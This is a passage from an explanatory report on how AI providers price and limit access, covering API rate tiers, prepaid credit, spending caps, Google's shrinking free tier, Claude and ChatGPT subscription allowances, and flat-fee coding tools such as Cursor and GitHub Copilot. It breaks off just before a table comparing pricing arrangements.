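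Anthropic has gone further and no longer moves customers to a higher tier for buying credit, according to *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, though customers who use at least half of their current limits can ask for more. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers could move up as soon as their total credit purchases reached $5, $40, $200 or $400. New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier below the ones in the table, which Anthropic says helps prevent fraud. That makes sense, since a thief with a stolen card can buy $400 of credit in a minute but would need months to build a record of ordinary use.

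For a growing product, the monthly cap usually matters more than the rate limit. The engineering assistant costs about 98 cents a conversation, so Anthropic's $500 cap covers roughly 500 conversations a month. The rate limit would allow all of them in about 20 minutes. At 1,000 conversations a month, the $985 bill barely fits the Build tier, and at 20,000 the company needs the Scale tier.

### Paying in advance

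A provider that bills at the end of the month lends each customer up to a month of computing, and some customers will go bankrupt, dispute the bill or turn out to have used someone else's card. With prepaid credit, the customer pays first and the provider deducts the price of each request from the balance, so the customer is lending to the provider instead. OpenAI can therefore give a customer who has bought $500 of credit a monthly cap of $200,000 while lending them almost nothing.

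New OpenAI accounts use prepaid billing, with a minimum purchase of $5, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. Google's minimum is $10, and a customer can prepay up to $5,000. When the balance reaches zero, every program that depends on the account stops. Google doesn't automatically move the customer back to the free tier, so until they buy more credit or switch billing off, they can do less than a developer who never paid.

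Automatic top-ups prevent that kind of stoppage. The developer chooses a trigger and an amount, such as adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. OpenAI switches them on by default during setup, while Google leaves them as an option. Automatic top-ups also remove most of the protection that prepayment gives the developer, because a faulty program that keeps sending requests will keep triggering purchases unless the developer has set a monthly limit on them. Neither company counts manual purchases towards that limit.

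Unused credit normally expires after a year at both OpenAI and Google. Someone who buys $100 of credit and uses $5 a month loses $40, which makes each token they used 67 per cent more expensive. OpenAI credit bought in Japan after November 13, 2026 expires after 180 days, so the same customer there would lose about $70. The shorter period is probably because Japan regulates prepaid payments more lightly if they expire within six months. Both companies restrict refunds. Google returns the balance if a customer moves to monthly billing, but keeps it if the customer closes the account for another reason. Occasional users can lose less credit by buying smaller amounts more often.

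### Stopping a runaway bill

OpenAI offers both budget alerts, which send a message but let the program keep running, and hard caps, which stop it. It has not always treated a budget as a cap. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer set a $1 budget on a test project and exceeded it, receiving only a warning email. OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits. OpenAI now makes the distinction clear, and its hard limit returns an error when the customer reaches it.

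Spending can exceed even a hard cap. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous, and Google's project caps take about ten minutes to take effect. The customer pays for any usage in the meantime, as Stephen and Babar (2026) explained in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. A developer objected in *Feature Request*, on Google's forum, that a stuck program could run up thousands of dollars in charges in those ten minutes.

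Google has since reduced that danger by limiting how fast customers can spend. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) dates the limit to June 23. The limit is $10 per ten minutes in Tier 1 and $200 in Tiers 2 and 3. Where it applies, a ten-minute delay should cost a Tier 1 customer about $10 rather than thousands. Google doesn't apply it to every account, and batch jobs and long agent sessions can still overshoot a project cap.

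The monthly cap then limits the total a customer can spend. In Tier 1, a program spending $10 every ten minutes reaches the $250 cap in a little over four hours. In Tier 2, a program spending $200 every ten minutes reaches the $2,000 cap in an hour and 40 minutes. Google then pauses the service for every project on the account until the first of the next month, unless it agrees to raise the cap. Anthropic has a similar policy.

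Developers disagree about whether a provider's spending cap helps them. One who signed as Donald asked on Google's forum, "Why can't google cloud / ai just charge us and let us pay?" That is a fair question from a company whose customers are waiting. If an hour of service earns the company $500 and a runaway program might cost it $100, it should prefer an alert to a cap. A student with a prototype earns nothing from staying online and could lose a month's rent, so the student should prefer the cap. A provider's cap applies to both in the same way, so a business needs to ask for a higher one before its busiest month.

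### How Google's free access changed

In May 2025, Google offered free use of an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model for complex reasoning. Free users also got up to 500 Google searches a day through the API and could make images with Gemini 2.0 Flash. By August 2026, Google offered no free use of its newer Pro model or its newer image model, and free users of most models could try search only in AI Studio. The free tier still covered the latest Flash models.

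In July 2025, Google's *Rate limits* still listed quotas for each model. Google later moved them to AI Studio, which made changes harder to follow because developers no longer had a public list to check. In *Clarification on Gemini API free-tier quota reduction and paid-tier stability*, a developer told Google that the number of free requests had dropped significantly, and asked whether the cut was permanent and where Google had announced it.

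The larger changes came in the spring of 2026 and concerned payment more than free use. Seven months earlier, a billing fault had charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they had never used, according to PPC Land (2026). On March 16 Google introduced project caps and the current usage tiers, each with a maximum monthly spend. Developers could now move up tiers automatically, and with less spending than before. From March 23 Google could require new customers to prepay, and in April it publicly announced prepaid billing, starting with new accounts in the United States. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presented this as protection from surprise charges. Prepayment also protects Google from unpaid bills. Customers with a good payment record can later return to monthly billing.

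CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, wrote that Google removed its Pro models from the free tier on April 1. Google's announcements of the new tiers and of prepaid billing don't mention this, but its August price list is consistent with it.

Google then closed a second free route. Gemini CLI is an open-source program that lets developers use Gemini from a command line to write and edit code. When it launched in June 2025, free users could send 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, according to Amplifying. On May 19, 2026, Google announced that the program would stop working on June 18 for free users and for subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans. Businesses with enterprise licences and developers with paid API keys kept their access. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that service stopped that day.

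Google offered a replacement, Antigravity CLI, to everyone on the day of the announcement, so this was partly a change of product. Google said developers now needed several agents working together, and admitted that the new tool would at first lack some of the old one's features. FOSS Force (2026), a website about free software, objected that Google was abandoning an open-source program for a proprietary one.

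The free allowance had been worth a good deal to heavy users. At the August price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, without caching, a developer who sent all 1,000 requests in a day, each with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would pay $16.88 a day, or about $340 for 20 working days. Probably few people used that much, but those who did had the strongest reason to be annoyed and were the most expensive to serve.

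### Does giving access away pay?

Google has several reasons to give tokens away. Developers can test a model before asking for a budget, and once they have written and tested their prompts on it, switching models takes work. Google can also use the text they submit and the model's answers to improve its products.

It is unclear how much a provider gains when a free tier gets people into the habit of using its model. The evidence on switching showed that companies on Microsoft's cloud tend to stay with one model, while programmers on OpenRouter switch within weeks. A free tier therefore probably wins more lasting customers among businesses with settled products than among programmers who try many models.

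With a free tier, the provider pays for computing that earns nothing, and some customers who would have paid no longer need to. Some people will also try to take more than their share. Google applies its limits to a whole project, not to each API key (the password a program uses), so a developer can't get a larger quota by creating more keys in one project.

Google has given no figure in these notices for how many free users go on to pay, but a rough calculation shows what it would need. The free tier covers its cost if

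share who become customers × profit from each customer > cost of serving each free user

The 250 daily requests are worth $25 a month at list price. If serving them costs 15 per cent of that, which was Anthropic's ratio for its whole business, each free user costs the provider $3.80 a month, or $11.40 over three months. If a user who converts then spends $100 a month for a year and the provider keeps $85 of each month's payment, that user is worth $1,020. The provider would then break even if about one in 90 free users converted. If converts spend only $10 a month, it needs one in nine.

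Real free users probably cost less, because many try a few prompts and leave, and some of their requests run on chips that would otherwise be idle. But Google's serving cost may be a larger share of its price on a cheap Flash model than Anthropic's was across all its products. The calculation also credits the free tier with every convert, including people who would have bought access anyway.

The companies' actions are consistent with these sums. Google has kept cheap models free and reserved the expensive ones for paying customers. OpenAI, which can see how useful the data shared with it is, has twice extended an offer it first planned to run for about three months.

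### When the free access ends

During the trial the provider bears the cost, which the quota keeps small. The developer pays nothing, so volume and bill risk are close to zero, but price and capacity risk remain. The provider can lower the quota or withdraw the model, and a developer who has built on it must then pay, move elsewhere or shut down, as the GPT-3 testers had to in 2020.

Gemini CLI's free users had only 30 days' notice, the same as OpenAI promises for its free tokens. Google makes no comparable promise about the quotas in its free API tier. For the prototype with 250 requests a day, losing the quota would mean a bill of about $25 a month, which most developers could afford. A free website with 10,000 visitors a day asking five questions each would need 50,000 requests a day, far more than the old free quota allowed, and would owe about $5,000 a month at the same price per request.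 The quota at least makes such a site start paying before it becomes popular, which OpenAI's free beta did not do for PhilosopherAI.

Developers can pay to replace lost quota, but paying doesn't take back data they have already sent. Linking a billing account only changes how Google treats later prompts. Google may already have used the earlier ones, and a reviewer may have read them.

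## Subscriptions with usage limits

Developers who outgrow a free quota can buy a monthly plan instead of paying per token. Anthropic and OpenAI sell plans for $20 to $500 a month that cover use of their models up to a limit. The plans include the companies' chat services, but many programmers buy them for the coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again, so one instruction can set off a long series of requests. Those requests get expensive at token prices, so a plan can be a very good deal for the programmer but a poor one for the company.

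### Signing in or using a key

Users can sign in to Claude Code with an API key or a Claude login. Anthropic charges API key users the list price for every token, so the 30-turn conversation priced earlier would cost 98 cents. With a Claude login, the same conversation would use part of the plan's allowance and add nothing to the bill.

A subscription login covers the subscriber's own work. According to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage," and developers who build products for other people should use API keys. They may not put a Claude login into their own app or send their customers' requests through a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, but they may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code if each user signs in with their own account. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* also prohibits reselling access and sharing a login.

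The company building the engineering assistant could therefore buy subscriptions for its programmers, but the assistant itself would need an API key. Anthropic's $20 Pro plan includes no API use, while the more expensive Claude plans come with the monthly API credits described earlier. OpenAI began offering promotional API credits to eligible Pro and Business subscribers on October 28, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

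OpenAI charges extra for prompts above 272,000 tokens when a developer uses Codex with an API key, but not when the developer uses a ChatGPT login.

### The plans on sale

These were the main individual plans in late November 2026. OpenAI's five-hour limits are as of August.

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly allowance | Five-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | Size not published | Yes |
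| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times Pro, with a separate limit for Fable | Yes, 5 times Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro, with a separate limit for Fable | None for verified accounts |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Size not published | Yes |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Doubled on October 29 | No |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | More than Pro 100 | No |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | Highest of the Pro plans; includes Ultrafast | No |

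The Max figures come from Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* and the Ultra multiple from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026). Together they show that Anthropic gives no volume discount on the weekly allowance, since five times the price buys five times the use and ten times the price buys ten. That may surprise people who bought the $200 plan under its old name, Max 20x, which Anthropic advertised at launch as "20x more usage than Pro". EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the new name did not change the weekly allowance, so the 20 presumably described the five-hour limit.

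### How the meter works

Neither company states a plan's limit in tokens. Subscribers see gauges that run from 0 to 100 per cent, usually one for the current five hours and one for the week. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and the AI industry, has tried to work out what is behind them. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, describe the monthly fee as buying a number of hidden credits. Each request uses some of them up:

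credits used = (fresh input × its credit rate) + (cache writes × their credit rate) + (cache reads × their credit rate) + (output × its credit rate)

The formula has the same form as the token charge on a metered bill, but the customer can't see the rates. Each model has its own set of rates, and the ratios between them can differ a good deal from the ratios between list prices. A plan's API-equivalent value (what its allowed usage would cost at list prices) therefore depends on the model and the kind of work.

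Suppose a plan includes 1,000 credits a month for Claude Opus 5.5. At list price, one credit covers $1 of input, cache writes or output, or $4 of cache reads. This example uses real token prices but invented credit rates.

| Work | Cost with an API key | Credits used | Times it fits in a month | API-equivalent value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10,000-token report from a short brief | $0.20 | 0.20 | 4,970 | $1,000 |
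| The 30-turn conversation | $0.98 | 0.77 | 1,300 | $1,280 |
| The same conversation at 100 turns | $4.46 | 2.69 | 372 | $1,660 |

The third subscriber gets 66 per cent more for the same fee than the first, because long conversations consist mostly of cache reads. Coding agents usually run long sessions, so their users would also get more for the fee under these rates. If the plan counted cache reads at more than list price, the third subscriber would get less than the first.

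OpenAI used to give subscribers their limits as approximate numbers of messages. In April 2026, VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Plus allowed 20 to 100 Codex messages every five hours on GPT-5.4 and 60 to 350 on a smaller model. The ranges were wide because a message can ask for anything from a spelling correction to a rewrite of half the program.

Codex's faster modes also use up the allowance more quickly, at 2.5 times the standard rate for Fast mode and 8 times for Ultrafast. An allowance that would last 40 hours at standard speed would last 16 hours in Fast mode and 5 in Ultrafast, assuming the same rate of token use. The multipliers are lower for OpenAI's token-billed business customers, whom it charges twice the standard rate for Fast mode and six times for Ultrafast.

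### Two windows

The weekly limit caps what a subscriber can cost the company in total, and the five-hour limit spreads out the subscriber's use. If one five-hour window held a tenth of the week's allowance, using the full allowance would take ten windows, or 50 hours, so a developer could not save it all for the day before a deadline.

OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit after it released GPT-5.6 and restored it for Plus subscribers on August 25 (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). The company said the limit would help it manage computing capacity while keeping weekly use generous. This is reasonable for a provider whose chips are full at some hours and idle at others, though it suits people who work steadily better than those who code only on Saturdays.

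Anthropic resets the weekly usage limit at a fixed time assigned to each account, whether or not the subscriber has used the allowance. A developer who takes a week's holiday still pays for that week, about a quarter of the monthly fee.

A developer who reaches the limit can wait for the reset or pay for more. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who switch on usage credits can continue at standard API rates, with an optional monthly spending cap, so their usage beyond the plan's limit is metered. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* lists discounts for buying in bulk, from $50 of usage for $45 up to $1,000 of usage for $700. Anthropic won't refund unused credits if the subscriber cancels, and credits bought on or after December 7, 2026 will generally expire after a year.

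### What an outside firm measured

SemiAnalysis tried to estimate the hidden rates by testing one token type at a time. It repeated a prompt designed to use a lot of one type and as little as possible of the others, and recorded how far the gauge moved. If 500,000 output tokens moved the weekly gauge by four points, the weekly limit would be 12.5 million output tokens. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, that is $250 a week, or a little over $1,000 a month. (These numbers are invented too.) With the same test for cache writes, cache reads and fresh input, one can work out how much of the gauge any mixture of tokens would use. The runs have to be long because, if the gauge shows only whole percentages, a movement of four points could really be close to three or five.

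SemiAnalysis's best-known estimates are from June and use a simpler method. Its staff bought every paid Claude and ChatGPT plan, ran long coding tasks until they hit the weekly cap, and priced the tokens at API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. TechSpot reports that the $200 plans allowed about $8,000 of use a month on Claude and up to $14,000 on ChatGPT. Both figures are upper limits, since a subscriber would have to exhaust the allowance every week to reach them, and SemiAnalysis tested only one kind of work.

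By October the ranking had reversed, and Megalaa and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's plans were worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's. OpenAI had just halved the allowance for new Pro 200 subscribers, which explains some of the gap but far from all of it. New models, changed credit rates and lower list prices probably account for much of the rest. If a provider halves a model's list price and leaves the plan unchanged, the plan's API-equivalent value also halves, though the subscriber can do as much work as before. OpenAI's increases at the end of October will have narrowed the gap again.

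SemiAnalysis also estimates that subscriptions bring in about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 per cent of the computing the company uses to serve models. On those shares, Anthropic gets about six times as much revenue from a chip serving metered customers as from one serving subscribers. SemiAnalysis calls its numbers rough, and it sells the financial model they come from.

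Megalaa and colleagues describe the plans as heavily subsidised, which is true relative to list prices, but the plans look less subsidised when measured against cost. If subscribers accounted for 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 40 per cent of its serving cost in the first half of 2026, they would have paid $1.63 billion and cost $0.96 billion to serve, or 59 cents for each dollar they paid. Metered customers would have cost about 10 cents per dollar. This calculation combines one firm's October estimate of the shares with Anthropic's totals for January to June, and it treats a share of computing as a share of cost. But it suggests that subscription revenue can cover the cost of serving subscribers, even while Anthropic loses money on the heaviest users.

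### When a subscriber costs more than the fee

The provider breaks even on a subscriber when

API-equivalent use = monthly fee / serving cost per dollar of list-price use

If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of usage at list prices, a $200 plan breaks even at $1,333 of usage a month, a $100 plan at $667 and a $20 plan at $133. A subscriber who reached SemiAnalysis's $8,000 ceiling would cost $1,200 to serve, a loss of $1,000 on the $200 plan.

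The 15-cent figure is the company-wide average calculated earlier, so it is only a rough guide, particularly for a coding agent, whose usage is mostly cache reads.

The 15-cent figure divides Anthropic's costs by its revenue. Subscribers and customers with discounts pay less than list price, so the list-price value of the tokens Anthropic served was higher than its revenue, and the cost per list-price dollar was lower than 15 cents. The 10 cents estimated for metered customers may be closer, and would put the break-even point for a $200 plan near $2,000 of list-price use. OpenAI's costs may be quite different.

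A subscription plan can be profitable even if some subscribers aren't. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month, for a total of $20,000. If 90 of them each use $500 a month at list prices and ten each use $8,000, and serving them costs 15 cents per dollar of that usage, the provider spends $18,750 and keeps $1,250. If five of the light users start running agents all day and reach the $8,000 limit, the cost rises to $24,375 and the plan loses $4,375, even though its price and limits haven't changed. The plan also tends to attract heavy users, because they gain the most from a flat fee.

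### Changes to the limits in 2025 and 2026

Heavy users can cost a provider more than they pay for a subscription, and Anthropic ran into this problem early. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for Pro and Max, to start in late August. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, which estimated that the limits would affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that use came to $20,000 at list price, it would cost $3,000 to serve at 15 cents per dollar of list-price use. In the first half of 2025, serving took nearly 90 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, and at that rate the same use would have cost nearly $18,000. That ratio was so high partly because of users like this one.

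Both companies have changed their plans many times since:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Weekly limits begin on Pro and Max |
| April 9, 2026 | OpenAI | New $100 Pro plan |
| May 13 to August 31, 2026 | Anthropic | Weekly Claude Code limits raised by 50 per cent |
| July 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5 leaves the Pro plan's included limits |
| August 25, 2026 | OpenAI | Five-hour limit returns for Plus |
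| September 14, 2026 | Anthropic | Weekly Claude Code limits raised permanently by 25 per cent |
| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI | New $500 plan; smaller allowance on the $200 plan |
| October 29, 2026 | OpenAI | Cut to the $200 plan cancelled; other Pro allowances doubled |
| October 30, 2026 | Anthropic | No five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts |

OpenAI's retreat in October was the most public. Constantin (2026) reported in *A new renaissance of creativity* that the company planned to halve the allowance on the $200 plan from October 30. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance for a month. OpenAI justified the cut by citing its "increasingly efficient models". That reasoning has some merit, since a model that needs half the tokens for a job can do the same work on half the allowance. Subscribers objected, and OpenAI cancelled the change a day before it was due to start.

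McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reported that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans, but many subscribers to the $200 plan got less than that. According to the release notes, those on the old allowance kept it, and only those on the reduced one had theirs doubled, back to the old level. The $100 plan's limit did double. If it was previously five times that of Plus, as OpenAI used to advertise, the plan now allows ten times as much use as Plus for five times the price.

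Anthropic has also made concessions. It temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 per cent, and extended the promotion to July 19 (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*), then to August 19, and then to August 31 (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*). At the end of August it announced a permanent 25 per cent rise (Saini 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*). If that rise is measured from the ordinary level, subscribers ended up with a sixth less than they had during the promotion. Megalaa and colleagues attribute Anthropic's repeated concessions to competition from OpenAI, which had won goodwill and Codex users by resetting subscribers' limits early.

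Pro subscribers permanently lost Fable 5 as part of their subscription, though the fee stayed at $20. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, after July 19 they could use the model only through usage credits at pay-as-you-go rates, with some free credit to soften the change.

### Running other people's agents on a subscription

The sharpest dispute has been over which programs may use a subscription. Many people connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run all day, to their Claude plans. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped covering this use under the plans' usage limits and required people to pay for it separately, at API rates or through discounted bundles. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reported that subscribers got a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. According to an email seen by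 InfoWorld, they had until April 17 to claim it.

Anthropic's reason was capacity, because outside agents were using more than it had planned for and it wanted to put its own products first. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that agents are a problem for flat pricing because a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can generate thousands of requests without a break. Outside programs may also make less efficient use of caching, and under a flat fee the provider bears the extra cost.

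OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, according to The Next Web (2026), which reported that some users would pay up to 50 times as much as before. An analyst at the research firm Forrester who had been running the program on a Max plan found that it cost $25 to $50 a day once metered, or $750 to $1,500 a month (*OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*). If serving that usage cost Anthropic 15% of the metered price, it would have spent $113 to $225 a month and roughly broken even on this self-described demanding user's $200 plan.

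Anthropic could afford limits of several thousand dollars on a $200 plan only because most subscribers stayed far below them, and an agent that runs through the night uses much more of the allowance. This weakens the subscribers' best argument, which is that they had bought an allowance and, if the limits were set correctly, it shouldn't matter which program used it up, since a token costs the same to serve either way. Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone, or kept them high and excluded the programs most likely to reach them. It chose the second, which was better for ordinary subscribers and worse for those who relied on OpenClaw for their daily work. The exclusion also steered OpenClaw users towards Claude Code, which Anthropic would have had reason to want even with chips to spare.

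In May Anthropic offered to let subscribers use outside agents again, but on a separate monthly credit worth $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, with further use charged at API rates, according to eWeek's *Claude Agent Users Face New Monthly Credit Caps in the Coming Weeks*. The credit equalled the subscription fee, so it removed the whole advantage of a flat plan for this kind of use. The credit would also have covered scripts that run Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Replies on X were hostile, and some people said they were moving to Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

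Anthropic paused the change on June 15, so scripts and outside apps continued to draw on the ordinary subscription limits. In October it confirmed that its software kit for building agents still draws on those limits when the user signs in with a Claude plan. It continues to ban developers from routing their customers' requests through those plans. OpenAI was more permissive in September, when it introduced a limited preview that lets participating apps use the ChatGPT allowance of eligible Plus and Pro subscribers. Subscribers choose the apps and set a limit for each, and OpenAI chooses who participates.

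According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, Anthropic used to charge large companies a flat $200 a month for a heavy user and $40 for a standard one. It replaced this with a seat fee of $20 for technical staff and $10 for others, plus metered tokens. Before any discount, an engineer who uses $1,000 of tokens a month now costs the employer $1,020 instead of $200, and one who uses $30 costs $50.

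### A fixed fee for a variable amount

A subscriber who leaves usage credits off knows exactly what they will pay, but not how much work they will get for it. Both companies can change how much work the fee covers without changing the price. Anthropic also reserves the right to add further limits at its discretion and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service.

Suppose a developer on a $200 plan does work worth $1,500 a month at list prices, and the provider reduces the allowance to $1,000. The developer can stop two-thirds of the way through each week or buy the missing $500 of use. On Claude, two $250 bundles would cost $400, bringing the month's total to $600, three times the previous cost of the same work, even though the subscription price is unchanged.

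Subscribers may not be able to tell when a limit has changed, since they have no published number to compare with. On November 25 OpenAI told Codex users by email that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had "used less of your allowance than intended" and that they might now reach their limits sooner. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, noted that the email did not give the size of the correction. OpenAI had also decided to combine the ChatGPT and Codex limits from December. It said most people would not have to wait for resets more often than before, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is merging ChatGPT and Codex limits, and subscribers are annoyed*, but OpenAI did not disclose the size of the new allowance.

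OpenAI bills Pro subscribers monthly, so anyone who dislikes the new limits can leave within weeks. Leaving is harder for developers whose scripts and habits depend on Codex than for occasional users, and those developers are also the most likely to hit the limits.

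## Products that buy by the token and sell at a flat price

When a subscriber runs Claude Code all day, Anthropic pays only what it costs to serve the tokens. A software company that builds a product on Claude and charges a monthly fee is in a weaker position, because it pays Anthropic's price for the tokens its users consume. Heavier use raises the company's costs but not its revenue, which depends on the number of subscribers.

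### A hundred users at $20

Suppose a small company sells a coding tool for $20 a month and pays list price to run it on Claude Opus 5.5. Its 100 users have conversations like the 30-turn one priced earlier, which cost about 98 cents each with caching.

| Users | Conversations each per month | Fees | Token cost, 30 turns each | Token cost, 60 turns each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | $1,600 | $394 | $894 |
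| 15 | 20 | $300 | $295 | $671 |
| 5 | 200 | $100 | $985 | $2,236 |
| Total | | $2,000 | $1,674 | $3,801 |

The five heaviest users pay 5 per cent of the fees and use 59 per cent of the tokens. The company still has $326 a month left for salaries and other expenses, but two more such users would turn that into a small loss.

In the last column, the same people hold the same number of conversations, but the agent works for 60 turns instead of 30. Each conversation then costs $2.24, more than twice as much, because the history is longer. The company loses about $1,800 a month, and with 1,000 users in the same proportions it would lose $18,000.

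### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change the user's code. Its maker, Anysphere, bought access to most of those models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Until June 2025, the $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to these companies' models, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. Each extra request cost 4 cents, according to *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

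On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced its limit on the number of requests with a usage budget. According to Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025), Pro now included $20 of usage at API prices, and subscribers could buy more at cost. They also got unlimited use of Tab, which suggests code as the user types, and Auto, which chooses the model for them. The company explained that newer models could use far more tokens on long tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

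For typical users, the change was small. Cursor estimated that $20 covered about 225 median requests to Claude Sonnet 4, down from 250 under the old rule. It estimated 550 for Gemini and 650 for GPT-4.1, both up from 500. A median Sonnet request therefore cost about 8.9 cents. Someone whose requests used ten times as many tokens would have spent the $20 after about 22 requests. Under the old rule, the same person could have made 250 such requests, which would have cost over $220 at API prices.

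Cursor had good reasons for the change but explained it badly. It described the new allowance as "rate limits", and many subscribers did not realise that "unlimited usage" applied only to Auto. Gülen (2025) reported in *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn’t warn you about* that some who kept choosing their own model ran up unexpected charges. On July 4 Cursor apologised and offered refunds for surprise charges since June 16. Customers who had opted out could keep the old plan, but no longer paid a fixed 4 cents for extra requests.

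Team customers moved to the new terms at their first renewal after September 15. The old terms included 250 Sonnet requests a month and charged 8 cents for each extra one (Truell, 2025, *Updates to Teams pricing*). Truell, who ran the company, gave the same reason for the change as before.

The budget capped Cursor's losses but left little room for profit. A subscriber who used the whole $20 cost Cursor as much at list prices as the subscription brought in, before any use of Tab or Auto. To make a profit, Cursor needed subscribers who used less than they had paid for, discounts from the model companies, or cheaper models of its own.

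In June 2026 Cursor rebuilt its team plans around its own model, Composer 2.5. It divided each seat's included usage into one pool for Composer and Auto and another for other companies' models (*Improvements to Teams Pricing*, 2026). A Standard seat stayed at $40 a month, and a new Premium seat offered five times the usage for $120. Cursor said it made the changes because the choice of model matters most for cost and a few power users account for most of a team's spending. It expected the Composer pool on a Premium seat to cover a month of heavy agent work for 99 per cent of users.

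Customers wanted to know the size of the second pool. In fan.zhang's thread on Cursor's forum, *How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*, staff replied that they did not quote a dollar amount for team plans. Another customer objected that a seat used to come with a known $20 of usage. The amount affects whether a Premium seat is worth buying. If a Standard seat still included $20 of other companies' models, a Premium seat would include $100. An engineer who used $100 of Claude would then pay $120 either way, as the Premium fee or as the $40 Standard fee plus $80 of extra usage, so the Premium seat would be worth buying only for its larger Composer pool.

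In August Cursor also removed the promise of "at least $20" of such usage from its documentation for individual plans, as TechDevNotes recorded.

By then SpaceX owned Cursor, and in October it combined the editor, its Grok models and the social network X in one subscription. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), new customers get an allowance for SpaceX's own models and pay API list prices for other companies' models, while existing subscribers may keep their old plans. Someone who uses $20 of Claude a month could pay $20 in total on the old Pro plan, if its pool is still that large, but would pay $50 on the new $30 plan. Subscribers who switch cannot go back, according to KIberblick's *Cursor wird Grok Build* (2026), a German guide published the day after SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build.

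### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. It used to count use in "premium requests", with a multiplier for each model, and subscribers who ran out could continue with a cheaper model. When GitHub (2026) announced a new system in April, it acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. It called the old system "no longer sustainable".

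Since June 1, 2026, Copilot has charged for tokens at each model's API rates, and subscribers pay with GitHub AI Credits. The fees did not change, and each plan included credits worth exactly the fee:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Credits announced in April | Temporary credits, June to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

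Suggestions while typing still don't use credits. GitHub removed the fallback to a cheaper model, so a user without credits has to buy more or stop using the chat and agent features.

GitHub presumably added the temporary credits because it expected complaints from business customers. When the credits ended, allowances fell by 37 per cent for Business customers and 44 per cent for Enterprise customers. Individual subscribers got more than GitHub had first announced. By late August, ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* (2026) listed $15 of credits on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $200 on a new $100 plan. GitHub had little choice but to add credits, because a $10 plan with only $10 of tokens gives heavy users hardly any advantage over an API key.

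Businesses can now share credits between employees. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example work for one company and each has a $19 seat. Together they have $1,900 of credits, enough for their $1,674 of use. If each person's credits were separate, the heavier users would have to buy $900 of extra usage while the lighter users left $1,126 unspent. Sharing saves the customer $900, but GitHub gives up the profit it would have made from unused credits.

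Demand also strained the service. GitHub stopped selling Copilot Business online in April, and in late August sign-ups for the paid individual plans were still on hold. In September, GitHub began readmitting business customers who pay by card or PayPal, but it checked accounts more strictly and required payment for each seat before the user got access. It also announced that automatic code reviews would move from "Lite" to "Balanced" effort by default on September 28. The more thorough reviews probably use more tokens. Under the old system GitHub would have paid for most of the increase, but now it comes out of the customer's credits.

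### Ways to limit the loss

Both companies switched from counting requests to using credits and charged for use beyond the allowance, but a product maker has other options. The table applies five arrangements to the coding tool with 100 users, assuming that no user leaves or changes how much they use it.

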